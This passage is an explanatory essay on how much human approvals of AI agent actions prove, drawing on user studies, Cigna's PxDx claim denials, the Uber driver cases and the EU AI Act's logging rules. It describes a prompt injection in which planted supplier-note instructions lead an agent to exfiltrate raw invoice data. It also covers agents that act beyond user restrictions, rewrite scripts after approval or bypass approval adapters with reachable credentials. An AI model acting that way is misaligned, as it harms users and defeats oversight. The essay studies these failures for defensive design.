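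Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Another model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

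Auto mode also makes the source field in an approval log more important, because an "accept" may now come from a classifier.

### Four versions of the same request

Even an attentive user may approve a dangerous action if the prompt leaves out the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

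The researchers tested four approval prompts on 80 volunteers, 20 for each prompt. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of each volunteer's requests broke the restrictions the user had set.

| Prompt | What it contained | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
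| Exact action | The description and the exact tool arguments, such as file and recipient | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | The exact action, the user's original instructions, and every earlier event in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked summary | The same facts as the full log, organised around the consequence of the action | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

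In the invoice example, the linked summary would state that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The summary would not flag this as a violation, so the reviewer would have to compare the statement with the original instructions.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell from 66 with the conventional prompt to 39 with the full log, then to 29 with the linked summary. The second drop is less certain. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the estimated reduction from the full log to the linked summary is 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the summary may have made no difference. When a violation depended on several linked earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt.

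More information also takes longer to read. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would need about 27 minutes with the conventional prompt and 64 minutes with the full log. Under time pressure, many people would probably stop reading the log. The volunteers also had more reason to be suspicious than most users, because half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare.

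### What an approval is worth as evidence

These counts make it possible to calculate how much an approval should change someone's opinion of an action. The calculation compares how often people approve unsafe requests with how often they approve safe ones:

ratio = share of unsafe requests approved / share of safe requests approved

How strongly an approval indicates safety depends on the approval rate for unsafe requests divided by the rate for safe ones. If people approve both equally often, the ratio is 1 and an approval is no evidence of safety. If they never approve an unsafe request, the ratio is 0 and an approval proves that the action was safe. In Anthropic's figures, 86.4% of testers approved the planted command, while real users, whose requests were presumably almost all safe, approved 97%. Dividing 0.864 by 0.97 gives a ratio of about 0.89, which is only approximate because the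 two rates come from different populations.

Suppose that 100 of an agent's 10,000 requests are dangerous, a chance of 1%. At Anthropic's rates, people would approve about 86 of the dangerous requests and 9,603 of the 9,900 safe ones. The chance that an approved request is dangerous would then be:

86 / (86 + 9,603) ≈ 0.89%

An approval lowers the estimated chance that a command is dangerous from 1% to 0.89%, so it is almost no evidence that the command was safe. After 50 prompts, when testers approved about 95% of the dangerous commands, an approval lowers that chance only to 0.98%.

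| Approval | Ratio | A 1% chance of danger falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's figures | 0.89 | 0.89% |
| Conventional prompt | 0.60 | 0.60% |
| Exact action | 0.48 | 0.48% |
| Full log | 0.37 | 0.37% |
| Linked summary | 0.28 | 0.28% |

The lower four rows use the results from Hossain and colleagues. Those results are probably optimistic for everyday work, where dangerous requests are much rarer than in the experiment. An approval is still clearly better evidence when the prompt showed the full log than when it showed only a description, so an investigator should find out which kind of prompt the person had.

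A refusal is more informative than an approval. With the conventional prompt, people refused 54 unsafe requests and 10 safe ones, a ratio of 5.4. The ratios for the other three prompts were between 5.3 and 5.7. Anthropic's rates give a ratio of about 4.5, so a refusal would raise a 1% chance of danger to about 4.4%. A user who sometimes refuses requests, and refuses the right ones, leaves better evidence of attention than a user who approves a thousand requests and refuses none.

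The ratio is an average, and Adler, who approved the shop's misdirected refund, may be much more or much less careful than the people in these studies. The shop could measure this by occasionally sending Adler a refund request with the wrong payee, set up so that no money moves even if Adler approves it. It would need a fair number of tests, because catching two out of three is weak evidence of a person's usual rate. The results would also help divide the blame, because if most of the shop's staff approve the planted refunds, the approval screen is probably at fault.

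### Signs that a person was checking

A company could also try to record what the approver was doing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested several possible signs on 36 people who used a coding agent for short Python tasks. Smart glasses tracked their gaze, a watch measured their heart and breathing, and software logged their typing and cursor movements. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions.

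Participants corrected the defect in 28 of 71 tasks that contained one. In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An approver's later statement, "I checked it and was sure it was fine," may therefore be sincere and still be poor evidence that the check was adequate.

Gaze was not a reliable sign either. Across all the tasks with silent defects, people's eyes paused fewer times per minute when they resolved the defect than when they missed it. But among the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed another, the pattern reversed, with about seven more pauses per minute in the successful task. A company that used gaze to decide who had paid attention could easily accuse the wrong person. The heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish successful checks from failed ones.

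Time and typing were better signs. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they resolved it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, 62% against 43%, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But people who found a defect then had to correct it, which accounts for some of the extra time. A long pause before a click could also mean that the user was away from the computer.

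A very short interval is easier to interpret, which is why review times have also become evidence in lawsuits over insurance denials. Adler approved the request 14 seconds after the agent wrote its reason. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision with the conventional prompt took 16.3 seconds, and people using that prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Fourteen seconds would be enough to read one sentence and an amount, but probably not to open the order and compare customer numbers.

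What participants checked was more revealing than how much they did. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they went beyond the required automatic check, but often only by rerunning an example or asking the agent to review its own code. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant.

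This suggests that an approval log should record which documents the person opened and which tests they ran. If Adler had opened order 58213 before approving the refund, such a log would at least show that the correct customer number had been on Adler's screen.

The experiment's planted defects differed greatly in difficulty. Participants resolved 75% of those in the billing task but only 8% of those in another task, so 28 out of 71 is not a general rate for code review. Participants also reviewed finished code, which gives people more time and material than a prompt about a single command.

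### Clearer records and greater confidence

If people miss problems because an agent's record is long and repetitive, a clearer record should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies that tested this with a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, and the first two recruited employees of a large technology company.

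In the first study, participants used the agent's existing display, which showed its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of the participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

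The second study compared different summaries of completed tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, so part of the gap may come from the tasks themselves. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A reasonable process can still produce a wrong answer, for example when the agent visits the right website but copies the wrong price.

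The researchers then built a new display around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the old display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that describing an agent's plans and actions, as most products do, creates an "illusion of accountability". The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, the higher confidence suggests that companies could be misled if they test a new approval screen by asking staff whether they feel better informed.

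### Permissions given in advance

Many actions never produce a prompt because the user has already allowed them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python to run, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing everything. 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

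A person did make a decision in these cases, but perhaps weeks before the action and without knowing what the action would be. One click can also allow more than the user expects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt from OpenAI's coding agent Codex that asks to replace one word in one file. One possible answer tells Codex to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that can rewrite any text file the user has permission to change. If the agent later destroys a different file with that command, a log entry might trace the action to this approval, though the user was thinking about a single word.

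Past approvals don't always predict what a person would decide today. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who replayed recorded human decisions to test their Guarded Commits system, measured what would happen if software reused an earlier decision whenever the same situation recurred. For writing suggestions, the software could have skipped 72% of the reviews, but the reused decision differed from the person's actual one in about 38% of those cases. For code changes, situations matched much less often and the decisions almost never differed, because the software required both the proposed change and the test results to be the same. A "Don't ask again" option usually applies under much looser conditions.

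Standing permissions are still reasonable for actions that a user can easily reverse or that can't do much harm, such as reading files in a project folder. Without them, users would see more prompts and probably read each one less carefully. For accountability, the log needs to show which rule allowed the action, who created the rule, and when. It should not present an action allowed by the rule as a new decision by that person.

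### Commands that hide their effects

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In 80 reports, automatic approval contributed to the problem. In 31, a person had to answer a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to their files.

Short commands can be just as opaque as long ones. "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code the file setup.py contains, though it looks like a routine installation. "cargo build" compiles a program written in the language Rust, but if one of the outside packages the program uses is malicious, the command can also copy the user's login keys and change settings elsewhere on the computer. A log would accurately record that the user approved "cargo build", but the user would not have known that it would copy the keys. Reports like these can't establish how common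 such cases are, because people tend to publish dramatic failures and ignore the prompts that caused no trouble.

Zhong and colleagues propose letting people review effects instead of commands. Their file system, YoloFS, lets the agent work on a provisional version of the user's files. At the end of the session, it lists every file the agent created, changed, renamed or deleted, and the user decides whether to make the changes permanent. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tests with hidden harmful effects. In the other three, the changes remained provisional, so the user could still reject them.

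Approving such a list is better evidence than approving a command, because the user had a chance to see which files would change. The user still has to read the list, which could be very long after a large task. A review at the end also can't undo some actions, such as reading a password, so YoloFS asks before the agent opens sensitive files. YoloFS deals only with files, so it would not have held back the shop's €240 payment.

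### The approved action and the executed one

The harness may also carry out something different from what the person approved. *Approval Laundering* (2026) sorts these mismatches in coding agents into six classes, including changed arguments, a substituted tool, and a prompt that misdescribes the action. If a user reads cleanup.py and approves running it, but the agent rewrites the script before it runs, the log could still contain a genuine approval of "python3 cleanup.py" followed by that exact command, although the user had not read the code that ran. The paper also tests a signed approval token, which prevented one agent from using an approval meant for another but did not address changed arguments.

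Another risk is that an agent returns to an earlier point in its work after a failure, finds an old approval there, and acts on it again. Shah and Kathrotia therefore propose giving each approval its own number and recording how many times the harness has acted on it. The count would show, for example, a second refund made under the same approval. They note that current tracing standards do not include this count.

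Runs in existing collections often lack a recorded approval. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, examined three collections used in agent security research. They found explicit approvals in none of 6,899 runs in the first, 6 of 483 in the second and 2 of 571 in the third. None of the collections recorded when events happened, so an auditor could not tell from these logs how long a person took to decide or how old the consent was.

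The gaps make it hard to check even simple rules. The researchers used a program to test rules such as "no deletion without an earlier approval". Because the first collection contained no approvals, the program could only flag every action of a risky type, and it flagged actions in 29.3% of the harmless runs. Better record-keeping would not have solved this, because the user in that collection gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so nobody could have approved an action.

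These are test collections, and a company's own logs may be better. The same study also examined τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations whose rules require the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 52.5% of its 1,980 runs, the user clearly gave permission before the change. The agent had no separate approval tool, so these approvals were in the text of the conversation, and a search limited to logged approval events would have missed all of them.

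### Tying an approval to what the reviewer had

The log entry "Adler approved" doesn't show which version of the request Adler received, what evidence came with it, or which company rules applied at the time. *Guarded Commits* describes a system that stores these details with the decision and checks them immediately before the action. Its central component is a small program called an adapter, the only part that holds the credential for the irreversible step, such as the key to a payment account. The agent can ask the adapter to make a payment but can't make one itself.

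For a refund, the process would work roughly as follows. The system first fixes the version of the approval rules that applies. It then saves the evidence for the reviewer, such as the order and the customer record, together with the version of the software that displays them. When Adler decides, it adds an entry to a ledger with Adler's identity, the evidence, the rules and a hash of the exact request. Before paying, the adapter checks four conditions:

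- The agent's actual path to the payment included the required approval.
- The rules and the earlier ledger entries are the ones that the system fixed at the start.
- The request has the same hash as the one Adler approved.
- If the decision came from an automatic rule or an earlier approval, that source was valid for this case, and the ledger has a new entry for it.

If any condition fails, the adapter does not make the payment. For example, the third condition would fail if an agent changed the payee from 7741 to 7714 after Adler's approval. Adler could still edit a request before approving it, and the ledger would then keep hashes of the original, the edit and the result.

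All of this depends on keeping the credential away from the agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands where the user's login credentials are within reach, so an agent could bypass the adapter and act directly. They have tested the check for required approvals only on 999 artificial workflows they wrote themselves, and have not compared the system with one a company uses. A shop may be able to control a payment key, but keeping credentials from the agent would be harder for a programmer whose agent needs broad access to do its work.

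The system also can't show that the reviewer decided correctly. If the request named customer 7714 from the start, the hash would match and the adapter would pay the wrong customer. The ledger would then be most useful for deciding whom to blame. If the saved evidence contained only the amount and the reason, Adler could argue that the shop had never supplied the number of the customer who placed the order. If it contained both customer numbers, that defence would be much weaker, although the shop still couldn't prove that Adler had compared them.

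## Insurance denials and driver dismissals: human sign-off before the courts

Courts have heard real disputes like Adler's invented one with the shop. The US health insurer Cigna said its doctors had decided to reject certain claims, and Uber said its staff had decided to remove certain drivers. In both cases, the people affected replied that software had made the decision and that a person had at most signed off on it.

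### A denial every 1.2 seconds

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks a patient's diagnosis against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers the billed test or treatment medically necessary. If the diagnosis is on the list, Cigna pays automatically; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for Cigna. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds.

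In March 2023 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported on internal Cigna records it had examined with The Capitol Forum. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," said one former doctor, who estimated that 50 claims took ten seconds.

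An average like this is the total time divided by the number of claims:

360,000 seconds / 300,000 claims = 1.2 seconds per claim

All the doctors together would therefore have spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials. They may not have divided that time evenly, since a doctor who studied one claim for a minute and signed the other 49 in the batch unread would also average 1.2 seconds. But however they divided it, at least 288,000 of the claims must have taken less than 30 seconds each. If more than 4% had taken 30 seconds or longer, those claims alone would have pushed the average above 1.2 seconds (0.04 × 30 = 1.2).

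ProPublica's article doesn't explain how Cigna measured the time, but the number of denials gives a rough upper limit. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Two months contain about 40 working days, or 320 hours, so a doctor who did nothing else could have spent at most 9.5 seconds on each claim on average. That might be long enough to compare two codes, but not to read a patient's file.

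The source of a time figure matters because a target can look like a measurement. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024, republished by the doctors' organisation PNHP) is about Debby Day, who had reviewed cases at Cigna for nearly 15 years. It describes Cigna spreadsheets that gave each type of task a "handle time". For a prior authorization, a request to approve treatment in advance, it was four minutes. Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took, but Day and others said it was the most they were supposed to take.

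### Cigna's account of the system

The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* states that PxDx exists to pay doctors faster. It covers about 50 cheap tests and procedures, and Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it. The check happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from receiving care. A doctor who entered the wrong diagnosis code can correct it and resubmit the claim. Cigna also says that PxDx only matches codes and uses no algorithms or AI. In its reply to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether services were medically necessary.

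The 94% figure doesn't address the main complaint, which is about the claims that Cigna refused. Also, not every procedure on the list needed faster payment. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage in 2014, it was paying every claim for the test without review, according to a company presentation that ProPublica obtained. Cigna estimated that listing the test would lead it to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test.

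In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that summarises both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says the doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could then approve the denial. Cigna also says a doctor receives no more than 50 claims at a time, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*.

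A defender of the system could argue that the medical judgement came earlier, when Cigna wrote its coverage policies. If 50 bills are for the same test and none has a listed diagnosis, a doctor may need to check the rule only once. A standing permission for a coding agent works similarly, since a person approves a whole class of actions in advance. But Cigna's patients say its policies promised them a doctor's decision on each claim.

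### What the California court has decided

Several patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. The main decision so far is Judge Dale Drozd's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At this stage the judge had to assume that most of the patients' allegations were true, including the 1.2-second figure, and decide whether Cigna would have broken the law if they were.

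Cigna's policies said that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. Drozd held that the policies' plain language rules out letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also allows only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional to deny a claim as not medically necessary. Drozd thought that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

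Drozd also dismissed the patients' claims for the unpaid benefits, because they had not identified the terms of their insurance plans that entitled them to payment. Three of the six patients lost their claims about PxDx as well. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that Cigna had sent no such letter in these three cases. The patients alleged that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence of this, so Drozd accepted that PxDx had not processed their insurance claims. A missing letter is good evidence only if the system always produces one, and the patients had no records of their own to test that.

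According to the patients' complaint, another patient, Randall Rentsch, received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx. Cigna argued that he had sued too late. Drozd dismissed two of his claims for that reason but allowed a third, because its shorter deadline would have started only when Rentsch had "actual knowledge" of how Cigna used PxDx, and receiving a letter that mentioned it did not establish that he knew. Cigna has since denied sending the letter.

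The case has not reached a trial. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, the two sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They asked that the patients have until 29 October 2026 to request to represent everyone in the same position, with further arguments until March 2027. The trial is currently scheduled for the end of November 2027. Drozd's ruling therefore establishes that a doctor's click may not be enough, but it does not establish what Cigna's doctors did before clicking.

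### Uber's drivers and Article 22

European law addresses the same problem more directly. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way, as losing work does. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* notes that the right has limited exceptions. For example, a company may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract, but the person can then demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

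Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It doesn't apply if a person really made the decision, so companies have a reason to say that an employee did. Uber used this defence in Amsterdam when four drivers challenged it for deactivating their accounts over alleged fraud. It said that its software had only flagged possible fraud and that an "Operational Risk team" had made the decisions.

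Uber won the first round in 2021 without having to prove its description of the team. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that the drivers had not contested the description, and Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements as proven.

On appeal, the drivers argued that no person had meaningfully intervened. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal agreed in three of the four cases in April 2023. Uber had not shown that it had contacted these three drivers or given them a chance to respond, and the court considered the human involvement little more than symbolic. In the fourth case, Uber said it had interviewed the driver in person before the deactivation, and the court found this enough to make real human intervention plausible.

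An interview is better evidence than the existence of a team, because the interviewer has to know something about the accusation and hears the driver's answer. But it doesn't show that the interviewer took the answer into account or could have stopped the deactivation. The court accepted that the interview had happened because nobody disputed it, much as the lower court had accepted Uber's description of its team.

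The appeal court also ruled that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain its decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that a court found Uber had failed to comply that October and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. Uber maintained that human teams had carried out the reviews. That could be true even if the court was right, since employees can take part in a process without deciding anything.

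### What would show a real review

The EU's data protection authorities set a higher standard in guidelines they finalised in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A company can document all three requirements, but some documents are much better evidence than others.

An employer can discourage reviewers from using the authority their job description gives them. Cigna's medical directors could approve claims as well as deny them. But Day says that in 2020 her bosses warned her to work faster or risk losing her job, because she was clearing fewer cases than many of her colleagues. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. A regulator should ask what happened to reviewers who disagreed with the software or took longer than their colleagues.

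Competence is easier to prove, and Cigna's reviewers were licensed doctors. But doctors can't apply medical knowledge to information they don't have. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims the system sent for denial lacked even basic details such as the patient's race and gender. A company would need to save the evidence with each decision, as the Guarded Commits system does, to show what information the reviewer had.

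Review time is useful mainly for disproving a claim that the reviewer read the file. If reading a file takes at least two minutes, a decision made in nine seconds shows that the reviewer didn't read it, unless they had read it earlier. A decision that took ten minutes is inconclusive, because the reviewer may have been answering email, or may have read every page and misunderstood it.

A closer review can also go wrong, as it did with one of Cigna's denials. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. This reviewer had evidently seen some information from his records, but the test was meant to find out whether he had a deficiency, and it had found one. An outside reviewer later decided that the test was necessary, and Cigna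 paid.

Review times would also become less useful if companies expected courts to study them. A company could disable the "Deny" button for the first two minutes of each review. Its log would then contain no suspiciously short reviews, even if the doctors spent those two minutes on something else.

### What a low overrule rate can mean

Reviewers who sometimes reject the software's recommendation leave better evidence that they have a real choice. Their rejections also matter in European law. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A lender whose staff almost never depart from the score would struggle to argue that the staff make the decision.

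But a low overrule rate can also mean that the software is usually right. The rate depends on three things:

overrule rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, c is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer reverses, and f is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer reverses. Suppose two insurers each send 10,000 proposed denials to a doctor, and neither doctor reverses a correct one.

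| | Good software, careful doctor | Poor software, careless doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials proposed | 100 | 2,000 |
| Wrong denials reversed | 100 | 100 |
| Overrule rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong denials that reach patients | 0 | 1,900 |

Both insurers could truthfully report that doctors overrule the software in 1% of cases. An outside doctor could tell them apart by examining a random sample of upheld denials from each. In a sample of 200, the doctor should find no wrong denials at the first insurer and about 38 at the second.

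A high overrule rate isn't necessarily a good sign either. It may mean that the software is poor or that the reviewer reverses correct decisions. Calculating Cigna's rate would require the number of claims that doctors received and then approved, but former Cigna doctors said the PxDx column of the company's spreadsheet listed only total denials.

Successful appeals are a poor substitute because most people never appeal. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. In 2023 ProPublica reported on a letter to Cigna in which congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers noted that about 80% of a different group of denials, those of prior authorizations, were overturned. She worried that PxDx denials might be similar. If 5% of 300,000 patients appealed and 80% of them won, Cigna would reverse 12,000 denials. A critic could then cite the 80% of appealed denials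 that were wrong, and Cigna could cite the 96% of all denials that stood. Neither figure would show how many of the 285,000 unappealed denials were correct, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

### The person who signs

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that people can take the blame for automated systems they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. A control room light led the operators to believe the valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Many people still blamed the operators.

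Cigna's doctors are in a similar position. A medical director's name was on van Terheyden's denial letter, but other people had designed PxDx and decided which diagnoses to list. A former executive who helped conceive the system said Cigna's lawyers had approved it. If a regulator punished only the doctor who signed, Cigna could hire another and keep the same list. The California patients avoided this problem by suing the company. But the doctor is still partly responsible, since a doctor who signs tens of thousands of denials a month knows that nobody is reading the files.

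The argument for requiring a name is that it gives someone a reason to check. A doctor who might have to defend a denial to a patient or a medical board has more to lose than an anonymous team. Day's work suggests such checks can matter. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy. Day corrected the mistake, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. She caught it only because she took the time to examine the file, though her employer wanted her to work faster.

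A name is therefore more useful when the signer has enough time to check and can refuse without being punished. The people who wrote the rule should also be identifiable. Van Terheyden's letter came from a doctor who denied about 60,000 claims in one month. If the letter had also named whoever approved the list of diagnoses for vitamin D tests, van Terheyden would have known whom to ask about the rule that decided his claim.

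## The EU rules on logs, oversight and explanation

Nick van Terheyden's denial letter named a doctor, but not the people who wrote the rule used to deny his claim. In the European Union, someone affected by a fully automated decision can already demand an explanation of it. The AI Act will add duties to log what high-risk systems do and to let people oversee them. The table shows which question each duty helps to answer.

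| Provision | What did the system do? | Why? | Did a person understand in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12: logging | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Not required | Not required |
| Article 12: extra list for biometric identification | Times of use, database, images that matched | Not required | Names of the people who verified the match |
| Articles 19 and 26: retention | Logs kept for at least six months | No addition | No addition |
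| Article 14: human oversight | No record required | People must be able to interpret the output | People must be able to understand and override the system |
| Article 86: explanation | The system's role in the decision | The main elements of the decision | Not required |
| GDPR, Article 15: access | Which personal data it used | The procedure and principles actually applied | Not required |

### Which systems, and from when

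The AI Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices, and AI that serves as a safety component of such a product can be high-risk. The shop's refund agent and the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database probably fall outside both groups, in which case the Act would not require logs from them. Software that recommends removing drivers from a platform is probably high-risk, because Annex III includes decisions about ending working relationships.

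The duties on logging, retention and oversight don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems. Days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

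Many systems will be exempt even then. If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date exempts later units of the same design. A company that first sells a recruitment system in November 2027 could keep selling the same design without the required logs. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption may be less useful for products built on language models, because developers often replace the underlying model, but companies and regulators could disagree about which replacements are significant.

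### What Article 12 requires

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

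For most systems, the article does not specify which fields to log. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), interprets the required "traceability" as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

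This is mostly a question about what the system did. A log could pass that check and still record a wrong decision if the fault was already in the version the provider put on the market. When Horizon charged a branch twice for one payment, it may have been running exactly the software Fujitsu had released. Article 12's first purpose, identifying risks, could still help if the provider had logged mismatches between accounts.

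*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI work together. It proposes also recording changes of authority, human checks of the system, corrections, and who owned the final decision. Its best argument is that these events are relevant to risk because many serious failures come from confusion over who should check what. But outside the biometric rule, Article 12 doesn't mention reviewers or decision owners, so a provider could reasonably read it more narrowly.

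### Two names on a biometric match

Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of these systems, so the exception could cover much of the systems' use.

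Article 12 requires these systems to log at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The list doesn't include how long the two people looked, which images they compared, or whether one knew the other's answer.

That last omission matters because a second check catches far fewer errors if the second person copies the first. Suppose each of two officers would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the false matches. If the second always follows the first, both will confirm 30%. The log would contain the same two names in both cases. Even officers who never speak to each other may make the same mistakes, since a close lookalike is hard for everyone to distinguish.

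A police force could produce better evidence by hiding each officer's answer from the other until both have decided, then logging both answers and calculating how often the officers disagree. It could also insert known false matches and count how many each officer catches.

### Six months

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. A company that rents an agent from someone else and never receives the detailed logs has a narrower duty, because the duty covers only logs under the company's control. Cloudflare deletes its recordings of agents' browsers after 30 days, so a deployer that relied on them as its logs would have to copy them before then.

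A company can keep its logs for the six-month minimum and have none left by the time a court asks for them. Six months would have been long enough for Anthropic's search in July 2026, which found incidents dating back to April, but too short for the sub-postmasters, whose civil case reached judgment 19 years after Horizon arrived in branches.

CEN's draft would extend the retention period for systems with hazards that could cause irreversible harm. The provider would have to set a period long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. This rule is better than a fixed number of months but harder to apply, because the provider has to predict how long it might take to discover a harm.

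### An ability that no entry measures

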